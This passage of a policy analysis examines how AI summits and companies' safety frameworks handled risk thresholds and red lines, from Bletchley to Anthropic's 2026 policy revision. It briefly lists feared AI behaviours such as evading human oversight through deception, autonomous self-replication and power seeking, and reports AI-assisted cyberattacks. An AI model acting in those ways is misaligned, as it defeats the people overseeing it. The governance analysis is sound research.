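In September, Michelle Donelan had asked the companies, on behalf of the British government, to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October, five days before the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A government page that collects the policies also includes Inflection's.

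On the same day officials issued a guide to what such policies might contain, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One part of it, "responsible capability scaling", describes how a company could set itself a limit:

1. The company assesses a model's risks before developing it and again before deploying it.
2. It sets risk thresholds in advance, for example a level of added risk of cyberattack that no release may create. It ties each one to test results specific enough for different observers to agree on whether the model has reached the threshold.
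3. It commits to particular safeguards at each threshold, and assesses the risk that remains once they are in place.
4. It prepares to pause development or deployment in case a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.
5. It informs the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment.

This describes a limit far more exactly than anything in the declaration. It also leaves nearly every decision to the company, which picks the level of risk and may revise it from time to time. Officials suggested consulting outsiders, including governments, but gave nobody a veto. They wrote that the guide was not "government policy that must be enacted" and that companies were "best placed" to judge which practices applied to them. So before any minister arrived at Bletchley Park, Britain had asked developers to write the first draft of any limit, as a threshold they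 could satisfy with sufficient safeguards.

The day before the policies came out, Sunak had said of the developers that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework" (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*). One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that he seemed content to let them continue, and that his proposals had no mechanism to limit harm. But the government had few alternatives that autumn. As Sunak said in the same speech, only the developers were testing these systems for safety, so officials could hardly have set credible levels by themselves. The roundtable that Donelan chaired also concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate.

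In a rapid review, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the companies' published policies with the guide's 42 practices and found that the leading companies were not meeting them. The guide was voluntary, so the shortfall had no legal consequence.

### The testing agreement and the scientific report

On the second day, ten governments and the European Union agreed with ten companies that outsiders would test the next generation of models. The companies would support independent evaluation, and governments would build the staff and methods to carry it out. Testers would look for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety, before and after release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute for this purpose, with the first task of having tests ready for the models due in 2024.

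The testing agreement partly answered the complaint that developers were assessing their own models, because someone else would now examine them too. But the UK government's statement on the agreement does not define a failing result or require a developer to hold back a model that does badly. Cuéllar wrote that 28 governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, had joined the testing commitment. None of those four countries is on the official list, so he probably confused the agreement with the declaration. China had therefore acknowledged the danger but had not joined the agreement to test for it.

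The countries at the summit, now including Mexico, also backed a scientific report on frontier AI. Britain supplied the secretariat and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. It would summarise existing research and "not make policy or regulatory recommendations", according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio, whose call for red lines had come out two days earlier, now had an official role describing the dangers to governments but could not propose limits in the report. This restriction probably made it easier for governments with very different policies to support the work. The report has continued as the International AI Safety Report, with an interim edition for Seoul and the first full one for Paris.

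### A first step, or a free signature?

Cuéllar called the summit "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement". His institution had helped the British with it, so he was not a neutral judge, but the argument is reasonable. Governments are unlikely to forbid something together before they agree that it is dangerous, and at Bletchley the two leading AI powers signed the same description of the danger during a dispute over chips. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall and Gordon that rivals can cooperate on a shared interest without improving their wider relations. He cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported. Unlike the Bletchley declaration, that treaty contains obligations that a state can break.

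The Bletchley Declaration sets no limits, and this is the main reason for doubting its worth. No signatory had to change a law or delay a model to comply with it. The text required very little of any country, including China, which Truss had argued nobody could expect to abide by what the summit agreed. Drexel thought it a mistake to conclude from the summit that the United States and China were coming together on AI. He suggested that taking part in safety talks might benefit Beijing in other ways, such as buying time for its own AI development.

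Both sides can be right about the text. It required almost nothing of its signatories, but it also made it harder for them to dismiss catastrophic risk later as a fantasy. Whether it was a first step depends on what governments did next, particularly about the gates and the legal footing, which they had agreed to revisit in South Korea and France.

### The five questions

1. Does the text name the risk? Yes. It names misuse of frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and "issues of control", though the last phrase is vague.
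2. Does it promise a limit? No. Governments promised to study the risks together and to make their own national policies.
3. Does it state the limit? No.
4. Does it oblige anyone to keep the limit? No. It assigns developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but sets no limit for them to keep.
5. Does it provide for checking? No. The separate testing agreement gave some governments a way to examine models, but no agreed limit to test them against.

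## Seoul, 2024: ministers promise shared thresholds

The Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024 came closer than any other in the series to a limit set by governments. Ministers promised to identify the levels at which AI's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. No government is known to have put one forward by the time that summit opened in February 2025.

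### Who signed

On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, published with the other summit texts in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They supported AI safety institutes and took note of the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but did not mention thresholds. On 22 May ministers endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in which they promised to identify thresholds.

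Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the ministers' text. The countries were Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

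China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul. Its officials attended the ministers' meetings, as the legal news service MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK government, one of the hosts, stressed China's participation. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, says that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that Britain looked forward to further engagement. Neither source gives a reason for the missing signature. Any thresholds that came out of the ministers' promise would have lacked the agreement of one of the two leading AI powers.

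### The promise, clause by clause

Six of the thirteen numbered clauses in the ministers' statement concern safety, and the other seven concern innovation and inclusivity. The statement mentions the thresholds twice, in clause 1.2 and near the end.

In clause 1.2, ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available". A model that a company uses only in-house seems to fall outside those frameworks. Ministers also acknowledged a role in "identifying thresholds" at which risks would be "severe without appropriate mitigations". They did not limit this second role to released models, and it covered design and development as well as deployment and use.

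A threshold of this kind determines which models need safeguards. In the earlier pathogen example, the developer would know that the model needs a filter, but not whether one that blocks 99 in 100 requests is adequate. To settle that, governments would have to state how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place, which ministers did not promise to do.

Clauses 1.3 and 1.4 name two capabilities that "could" pose severe risks. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The other is the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. The ministers also said they needed more data on the risks from highly capable AI agents,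 systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Ministers planned to work on the thresholds with the private sector, civil society, academia and the "international community", listing the private sector first in both clauses that named these partners. Raman and colleagues, the Berkeley group that later proposed its own thresholds, took the promise as a sign that regulators wanted to challenge the limits companies set for themselves. Some may have wanted to, but the companies would have helped to draft the new limits.

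The third closing clause sets the deadline. Ministers "plan to collaborate" in identifying thresholds and defining dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. Even if they had fully succeeded, governments would have had only proposals to discuss. Ministers did not name a lead country, a drafting group or a body to receive the proposals.

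British officials described the ministers' statement in stronger terms. According to their press release, countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and the technology minister, Michelle Donelan, said that they would collaborate to "set" them. In the statement, ministers promised only to "identify" thresholds and did not call them shared. The British wording goes slightly further than what the other 26 countries signed, but it fairly describes what the hosts wanted, since thresholds that 27 countries identify together would presumably apply in all of them.

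### The ministers' list and the Beijing red lines

The table compares the dangers in the ministers' statement with those in the scientists' five red lines from Beijing. "Matched" means the ministers named the same danger, "weakened" means they covered only part of it, and "missing" means they left it out. The labels don't reflect how strongly the statement was worded, since the ministers prohibited nothing.

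| Beijing red line | Closest wording in the ministers' statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "Autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval or permission | Weakened: copying is covered, but building a more capable successor is not mentioned |
| Power seeking | None | Missing |
| Assisting weapon development | Meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | Weakened: nuclear weapons and help to states are left out |
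| Cyberattacks | None | Missing |
| Deception | "Manipulation and deception" as ways of evading human oversight | Matched |

Some of these marks are debatable. On weapons, ministers went further than the scientists in one respect, covering production, acquisition, use and delivery, while the scientists' phrase about weapons of mass destruction refers only to design. "Adaptation" might include some kinds of self-improvement. A system that evades oversight is arguably on the way to seeking power, although ministers did not mention power or influence.

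The omission of cyberattacks is harder to explain. Governments at Bletchley had named cybersecurity as one of their two particular concerns, yet ministers in Seoul did not list it among the capabilities that could pose severe risks. Cyberattacks soon became one of the best-documented misuses of AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

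### Did the scientists influence the ministers?

IDAIS wanted no system able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and ministers wrote of replication "without explicit human approval or permission". The dates are consistent with ministers having borrowed the phrase, and Yoshua Bengio had a part in both the Beijing meeting and the scientific report that governments discussed in Seoul. British officials may have been in Beijing too.

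This evidence shows that the scientists had opportunities to influence the text, but not that they did. Ministers did not cite the Beijing statement, and neither did British officials in their press release. Governments had already discussed biotechnology and loss of control at Bletchley, months before the Beijing meeting, and Raman and colleagues point out that the safety frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all deal with dangerous weapons and autonomous capabilities. Officials could therefore have written the ministers' list without reading the Beijing statement.

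The one documented link is a speech to the ministers' session by Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI. The Beijing-based organisation, whose newsletter had covered the Beijing dialogue, was one of ten academic and civil society groups invited to the summit. Tse said there was an "urgent need to broker consensus around international AI safety red lines". He invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that nobody could predict how AI would develop and that the worst outcomes were grave enough to justify acting before the evidence was complete. His proposal had three parts.

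1. Governments would define concrete red lines together. Tse suggested drawing on the Bletchley Declaration and on the Beijing dialogue's five red lines, and mentioned deception and autonomous replication as examples.
2. An international network of testers would look for early-warning signs in every major centre of AI development. Tse said that Chinese institutions were already testing models for cybersecurity threats and jailbreaking, and that academic laboratories there were evaluating autonomy and possible misuse in chemistry and biology.
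3. Governments would agree in advance on how to respond when a system crosses a risk threshold. The response might include compulsory safety research and human oversight until the developer had proved the system safe.

Tse's plan is less strict than the term "red lines" suggests. He described red lines as risks that "may be intolerable", and his response protocol would let a system continue once its developer had shown it to be safe. The Venice statement of September 2024, with its early-warning thresholds and safety cases, has much in common with his plan. Ministers heard about the Beijing red lines from Tse's speech before they left Seoul, but officials usually settle most of a ministerial statement beforehand, and Concordia AI did not claim that Tse had changed the wording.

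### The OECD asks how to set a threshold

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* on 26 July 2024, two months after the summit. The consultation cited the Seoul promises as a reason for the work. Stuart Russell, who co-convened IDAIS, co-chaired the expert group behind it.

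The consultation asked the public six open questions, including what strategies governments could use to identify thresholds and what requirements should apply to systems above them. It did not propose a draft threshold for comment. Forty-five people replied. The OECD and its partners then ran an expert survey and published both sets of results in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 invited experts took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

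| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
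| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted several parties to set thresholds together, much as ministers had planned, and they rejected leaving the job to companies, even for a transitional period.

They agreed much less on what a threshold should do. One of the most divisive questions in the survey was whether crossing a capability threshold should decide if a developer pauses. About a third had no view either way on whether thresholds should be numerical. Most thought a company should publicly disclose a breach, but they disagreed on what else it should do. Experts from the private sector were less supportive of requiring companies to notify an independent public body, with an average rating of 0.5 against 1.33 for everyone else.

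Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a bias in their survey. They did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and presenting 98 statements about thresholds may have suggested that they were. Some participants questioned the idea anyway. One respondent to the consultation wrote of risk thresholds that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

### The safety institutes and The Future Society

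The AI safety institutes had the technical staff to draft thresholds, but ministers had instead assigned them to share testing methods and data and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. The leaders' Statement of Intent, an annex to the Seoul Declaration, adds the joint creation of evaluations and "associated criteria, where appropriate". An institute could have interpreted that phrase to include thresholds, but none had been told to draft them.

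On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British institute and the OECD held a two-hour discussion of thresholds at a university outside the city. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ambition ministers set out in Seoul. It lists two panels, with speakers from the nuclear and aviation fields, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU AI Office, but no government proposal for them to discuss.

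*Insights from the AI Action Summit*, an account on OECD.AI of the session, shows that participants still disagreed about thresholds in the week the proposals were due. Some doubted that the precise risk limits used in aviation could be carried over to AI, because AI systems are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. The organisers finished with a list of open questions, including what anyone should do when a system crosses a threshold, and invited researchers to get in touch.

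Ministers had also listed civil society among their partners, and between September and December 2024, The Future Society and four French organisations consulted more than 10,000 members of the public and 200 experts in partnership with the Paris summit. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports strong support for "clear thresholds for oversight" and for a report card on whether companies keep their commitments. The full report came out in January 2025. According to Raman and colleagues, The Future Society and its partners asked summit attendees to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary promises, and wanted the safety institutes to help produce a roadmap for putting them into practice.

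The French organisers knew of these requests. In *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, the press release on the results, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot, thanked the participants and said she was glad that they were "calling us to action". The consultation could show that people wanted thresholds, but governments still had to write them.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, made more specific recommendations for Paris in *AI risk thresholds*. It asked the Seoul signatories to take the "first steps" towards international thresholds, which implies that they had not yet taken any. CFG suggested starting with interim limits expressed in words rather than numbers. A model would count as particularly risky if it could help synthesise biological agents, replicate itself or improve its own code. Governments would combine these criteria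 with a ceiling on the computing power used in training, and replace them with measurable limits as the science improved.

### After the deadline

There is no sign that governments took up CFG's suggestion or proposed anything of their own by February 2025, though officials may have exchanged drafts in private. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a commentary written as the summit ended, complained that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises but "ignored them entirely".

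Individual governments had limits of their own. The EU AI Act placed extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and an American executive order placed extra duties on those trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither was a threshold of severe risk in the Seoul sense, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The European Union was also drafting a code of practice for the most capable models. The second draft, from December 2024, would have companies state the conditions under which they would stop development, which left much of the judgement to them.

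In January 2026, nearly a year after the Paris summit, Jackson and colleagues wrote that there was still no published "single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds" to meet the Seoul goal. They found most cyber thresholds in companies' own frameworks and described governments' thresholds as "vague or high-level".

Later evidence is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In a February 2026 report on its meeting of experts two months earlier, The Future Society listed seven areas in which participants had discussed red lines, from the manipulation of children to the autonomous control of critical infrastructure, but cautioned that the specific limits they discussed did not have everyone's support. At their London meeting in April 2026, the IDAIS scientists were still asking governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for cyberattack, which suggests that governments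 had not already agreed on a set.

### Why the promise lapsed

Nobody was responsible for keeping the ministers' promise of shared thresholds. In the same closing section of their statement, ministers also asked for a scientific report on AI risks by the same date. The report had a chair, an advisory panel and a secretariat, and Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out on 29 January, twelve days before the Paris summit. The thresholds had none of these and did not appear. The report did have a six-month head start, and governments find it easier to sponsor a description of a danger than a limit on their own companies. Still, the summit process could produce work on time when somebody was in charge of it.

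Measurement was a real obstacle to setting thresholds. Several people at the Paris session described the difficulty of translating a level of risk into a level of capability that a tester can check, and the experts in the OECD survey agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking. These problems would have made any early threshold rough, but they don't explain why there was no draft at all, since ministers had promised only proposals for consideration. CFG outlined some thresholds, and Raman and colleagues published detailed ones, including the 25-point limit on help with weapons, in the month of the Paris summit. CFG also pointed out that regulators in radiology and food safety set interim limits by expert consensus when data are scarce.

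Changes of government affected the deadline less than one might expect. Britain elected a new government six weeks after Seoul, but its safety institute kept working on thresholds. In the United States, the Biden administration remained in office for eight of the nearly nine months between Seoul and Paris. In October 2024 it told federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI applications, according to Raman and colleagues. The new administration rescinded the executive order containing the computing threshold on 20 January 2025, three weeks before Paris, but any joint proposal should have been nearly finished by then. The change in Washington better explains why governments did not return to the promise afterwards.

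The French hosts also had other aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had reviewed the companies' safety policies at the time of Bletchley, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk in Paris were "not so much deprioritised as excised". He admitted that he and many others had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. A proposal would probably have been poorly received in Paris, and officials who expected this had little reason to write one. But France had also signed the ministers' statement, and the proposals were due before the summit, so governments did not need a place on the summit's agenda to draft them.

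The best explanation for the missed deadline seems to be that nobody was in charge. Political change and the hosts' priorities better explain why nobody faced consequences for missing it.

### The five questions

1. Does the text name the risk? Yes. Ministers named two, weapons and the evasion of oversight, but left out cyberattacks.
2. Does it promise a limit? Yes, though weakly. Ministers planned to identify thresholds and hoped to have proposals before the summit in France.
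3. Does it state the limit? No. It contains no threshold, and governments had not published a shared set by January 2026.
4. Does it oblige anyone to keep the limit? No. Ministers reaffirmed the "particular responsibility" of developers for safety, but gave them no level of risk or capability to stay below.
5. Does it provide for checking? No. Outside evaluators had no threshold to apply, and ministers did not arrange for anyone to check whether governments had kept their own promise.

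## Thresholds set by the companies themselves

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to set their own risk thresholds. The next day, ministers in Seoul promised shared thresholds, which never appeared. Under the commitments, each company decides how much risk from its own models is too much, and governments mostly find out afterwards. Of everything the summits did about limits, this approach has lasted best. Companies made further voluntary commitments in New Delhi in 2026, and lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York have built rules around the kind of policy that companies promised in Seoul.

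### Who decides at each step

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which has an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs. A company that follows the commitments takes these steps with its frontier models.

| Step | What the company promises | Who decides | Part for its home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks (I) | To assess each model before release and, "as appropriate", during training | The company | The company considers official test results "as appropriate" |
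| Set thresholds (II) | To state when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain how it chose that point | The company | Input "as appropriate" |
| Choose safeguards (III) | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | The company | None |
| Go ahead or stop (IV) | To continue only if the remaining risk is below the thresholds | The company, by its own assessment | None |
| Keep the system working (V, VI) | To improve its methods and give staff clear responsibilities | The company | None |
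| Tell others (VII, VIII) | To publish how it does all this, and how outsiders take part, "if at all" | The company, which may withhold sensitive information | Further details "as appropriate" |

In the second step, companies set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The commitments don't specify who deems a risk intolerable, but it must be the company, since the company sets the threshold. They also don't list the severe risks, so each company chooses which dangers need a threshold.

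A "home government" is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. It has an economic interest in the company's success, and the words "as appropriate" mean that the company need not consult it. Other governments have even less influence. People in all 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement might use an American company's model, but the only government that the clause on thresholds specifically mentions is the company's home government, in this case the American one. The other 26 would have input only if the company counted them among its "trusted actors".

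Under paragraph II, thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined. This clause might have given governments more weight if ministers had produced shared thresholds for companies to align with. Without them, it refers to little beyond existing treaties such as the weapons conventions.

Paragraph IV contains the promise closest to a red line. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below their thresholds. No government made a comparable promise to stop at any of the first three summits. But each company judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. The introduction also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. On a natural reading, a company could raise a threshold that one of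 its models was about to reach, explain why, and still claim to be keeping its commitments.

The companies' text does better than the ministers' statement on most of the five questions applied to the summit declarations. The companies promised limits outright, whereas the ministers had only an "ambition" to develop proposals. The companies also committed to keeping those limits, though only voluntarily, and their duty to publish gives outsiders a little to check. Their text does worse on naming the risk, because the ministers at least identified weapons and the evasion of oversight. Neither text states a limit, so one has to look for limits in what the companies published.

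### Who published a framework, and when

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed eleven shortly after the deadline. Ten came from the sixteen original signatories, although xAI's was still a draft. The eleventh came from Magic, one of four companies that joined later, the others being Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the commitments, records the last additions to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened.

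Nvidia had published the twelfth framework by March, according to METR (2025). METR still listed twelve in December 2025, and Williams and Freund counted twelve in March 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI.

That left eight of the twenty signatories without one. Six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts all eight as failing to honour their commitment, which is a little harsh on IBM and Samsung.

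All three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, are among the eight. Zhipu's chief executive had also signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing, two months before his company joined the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, however, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar promises at home by signing a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised safety assessments before release and testing throughout a model's life. But Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

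The Seoul commitments probably did some good. METR's 2024 comparison of such frameworks covered three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the next edition covered twelve. Some of the nine newcomers might have published without a summit, but a common deadline presumably helped. The companies that missed it faced no penalty beyond appearing on METR's list.

### What the frameworks contain

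A company can publish a framework and still leave out much of what it promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of the commitment. Its examples included Meta and xAI, although both had published something by then.

Companies broadly agree that frontier models could make cyberattacks worse. But when Jackson and colleagues compared the companies' frameworks in January 2026, several had no threshold for this danger, and the rest had set theirs at different levels.

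| Company | What a model would have to do to reach the cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their use, beyond what other public tools offer |
| Magic | Among other tests, make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws |
| Meta | Break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, quickly or for far less than criminals charge |
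| Microsoft ("critical" level) | Help a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or help experts use new methods against well-defended targets |
| xAI | No threshold yet, only a basic policy of refusing requests |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | No threshold, though they acknowledge the risk |

A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. A model that helps beginners exploit major flaws but saves experts little effort would reach Microsoft's critical level without meeting the threshold listed for Magic. Neither company is obviously wrong, but a regulator could not use these frameworks to treat similar models from different companies alike.

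Another problem with Amazon's wording is that a model crosses the threshold only if it helps an attacker more than "other publicly available research or tools" do. If those tools include rival AI models, the threshold rises each time a competitor releases a more capable one. Two companies with this rule could then take turns releasing more dangerous models without either crossing its own threshold.

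Companies have also chosen to address a fairly narrow set of dangers. Raman and colleagues found that the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic left out slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination or the decline of democratic norms. One reason is that a developer can test a model for knowledge of pathogens much more easily than for its effect on a democracy. But the people most likely to suffer these slower harms had no say in the decision to leave them out.

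### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Twenty-two days later it published a short model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. On 28 April the company expanded the card to 17 pages with details of particular tests, TIME reported. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

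On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Three more have since signed. The signatories accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, particularly paragraph VIII, on the role of outsiders. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release.

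Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which succeeded the safety institute launched at Bletchley. Google also gave TIME the names of three private testing companies, but admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release.

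Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on what "deploy" means, which they do not define. In April the head of product for Gemini explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental" and said that Google had already run safety tests. By then the company had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Paragraph VIII also has no deadline, so Google could argue that it complied by naming some testers to a journalist five months later.

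The parliamentarians have the better argument about the clause's purpose, because a safety report cannot help anyone question a release if it comes out when the model is already widely available. But nobody has the job of deciding such disputes, so the exchange ended with an accusation and a denial. The complaint was only about disclosure. Nobody accused Google of crossing one of its own thresholds, and until late April outsiders had very little evidence for judging whether it had.

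Other companies also treated their commitments loosely. TIME reported that xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, but each company decides which of its models qualify.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. For more than two years Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks at acceptable levels. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments contains nearly the same promise. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026.

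Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, the most dangerous biological threshold is the point at which a model could significantly help an expert team make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that its model will not make such a catastrophe significantly more likely, which would probably require security good enough to stop very capable thieves from stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It could therefore reach the threshold and continue without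 meeting the standard it considers adequate.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its relevant competitors can already make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. It does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which may well be the most likely situation and is the one where a limit is most needed.

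The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, and governments have no vote. If the two rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models impose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the decision.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The company had expected its thresholds to be clear-cut, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but this does not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and newer models had arrived by the time it finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and one company might be unable to build some of the planned safeguards alone. Above all, if a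 careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version allowed exceptions in an "extreme emergency", and in October 2024 Anthropic widened this clause to let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The promise to pause also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, but later came to think it was better to be honest about a promise's limits than to make one nobody would keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who feared a "frog-boiling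 effect", in which the danger rises gradually without setting off an alarm.

Besides changing the pause, Anthropic removed an earlier threshold for AI research, which applied to a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It kept only the much higher threshold of two years of progress in a single year. It also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and the references to cyber operations from the policy, without explaining why.

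An older revision changed the threshold for autonomous replication, the first item on the Beijing list. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards at this threshold. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, the company turned it into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more tests and faster preparation, because it had concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not justify the stronger safeguards. That conclusion may be correct, but the company was free to decide alone about one of the five things that scientists from China and the West had asked governments to forbid.

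Anthropic probably complied with the letter of the Seoul commitments, because it explained the changes publicly and at length. Version 3.0 is harder to reconcile with the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. As in the Google case, nobody has the authority to rule on this.

A red line on help with biological weapons would have required Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors were doing. It would also have required the competitors to stop, at least in countries that had adopted it. This answers most of Anthropic's argument, which is about the disadvantages of stopping alone. Anthropic, which has set its own thresholds for longer than any other company, seems to agree. It wrote that its recommendations would best come into effect through "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who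 would judge whether each company's safety case is good enough.

### If a model reached OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for cyberattacks. In the version that Jackson and colleagues quote, a "High" model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. A "Critical" model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

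Suppose OpenAI finds one of its models at the Critical level and wants to release it anyway. It gives full cyber functions to a small group of vetted testers and adds filters that make the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

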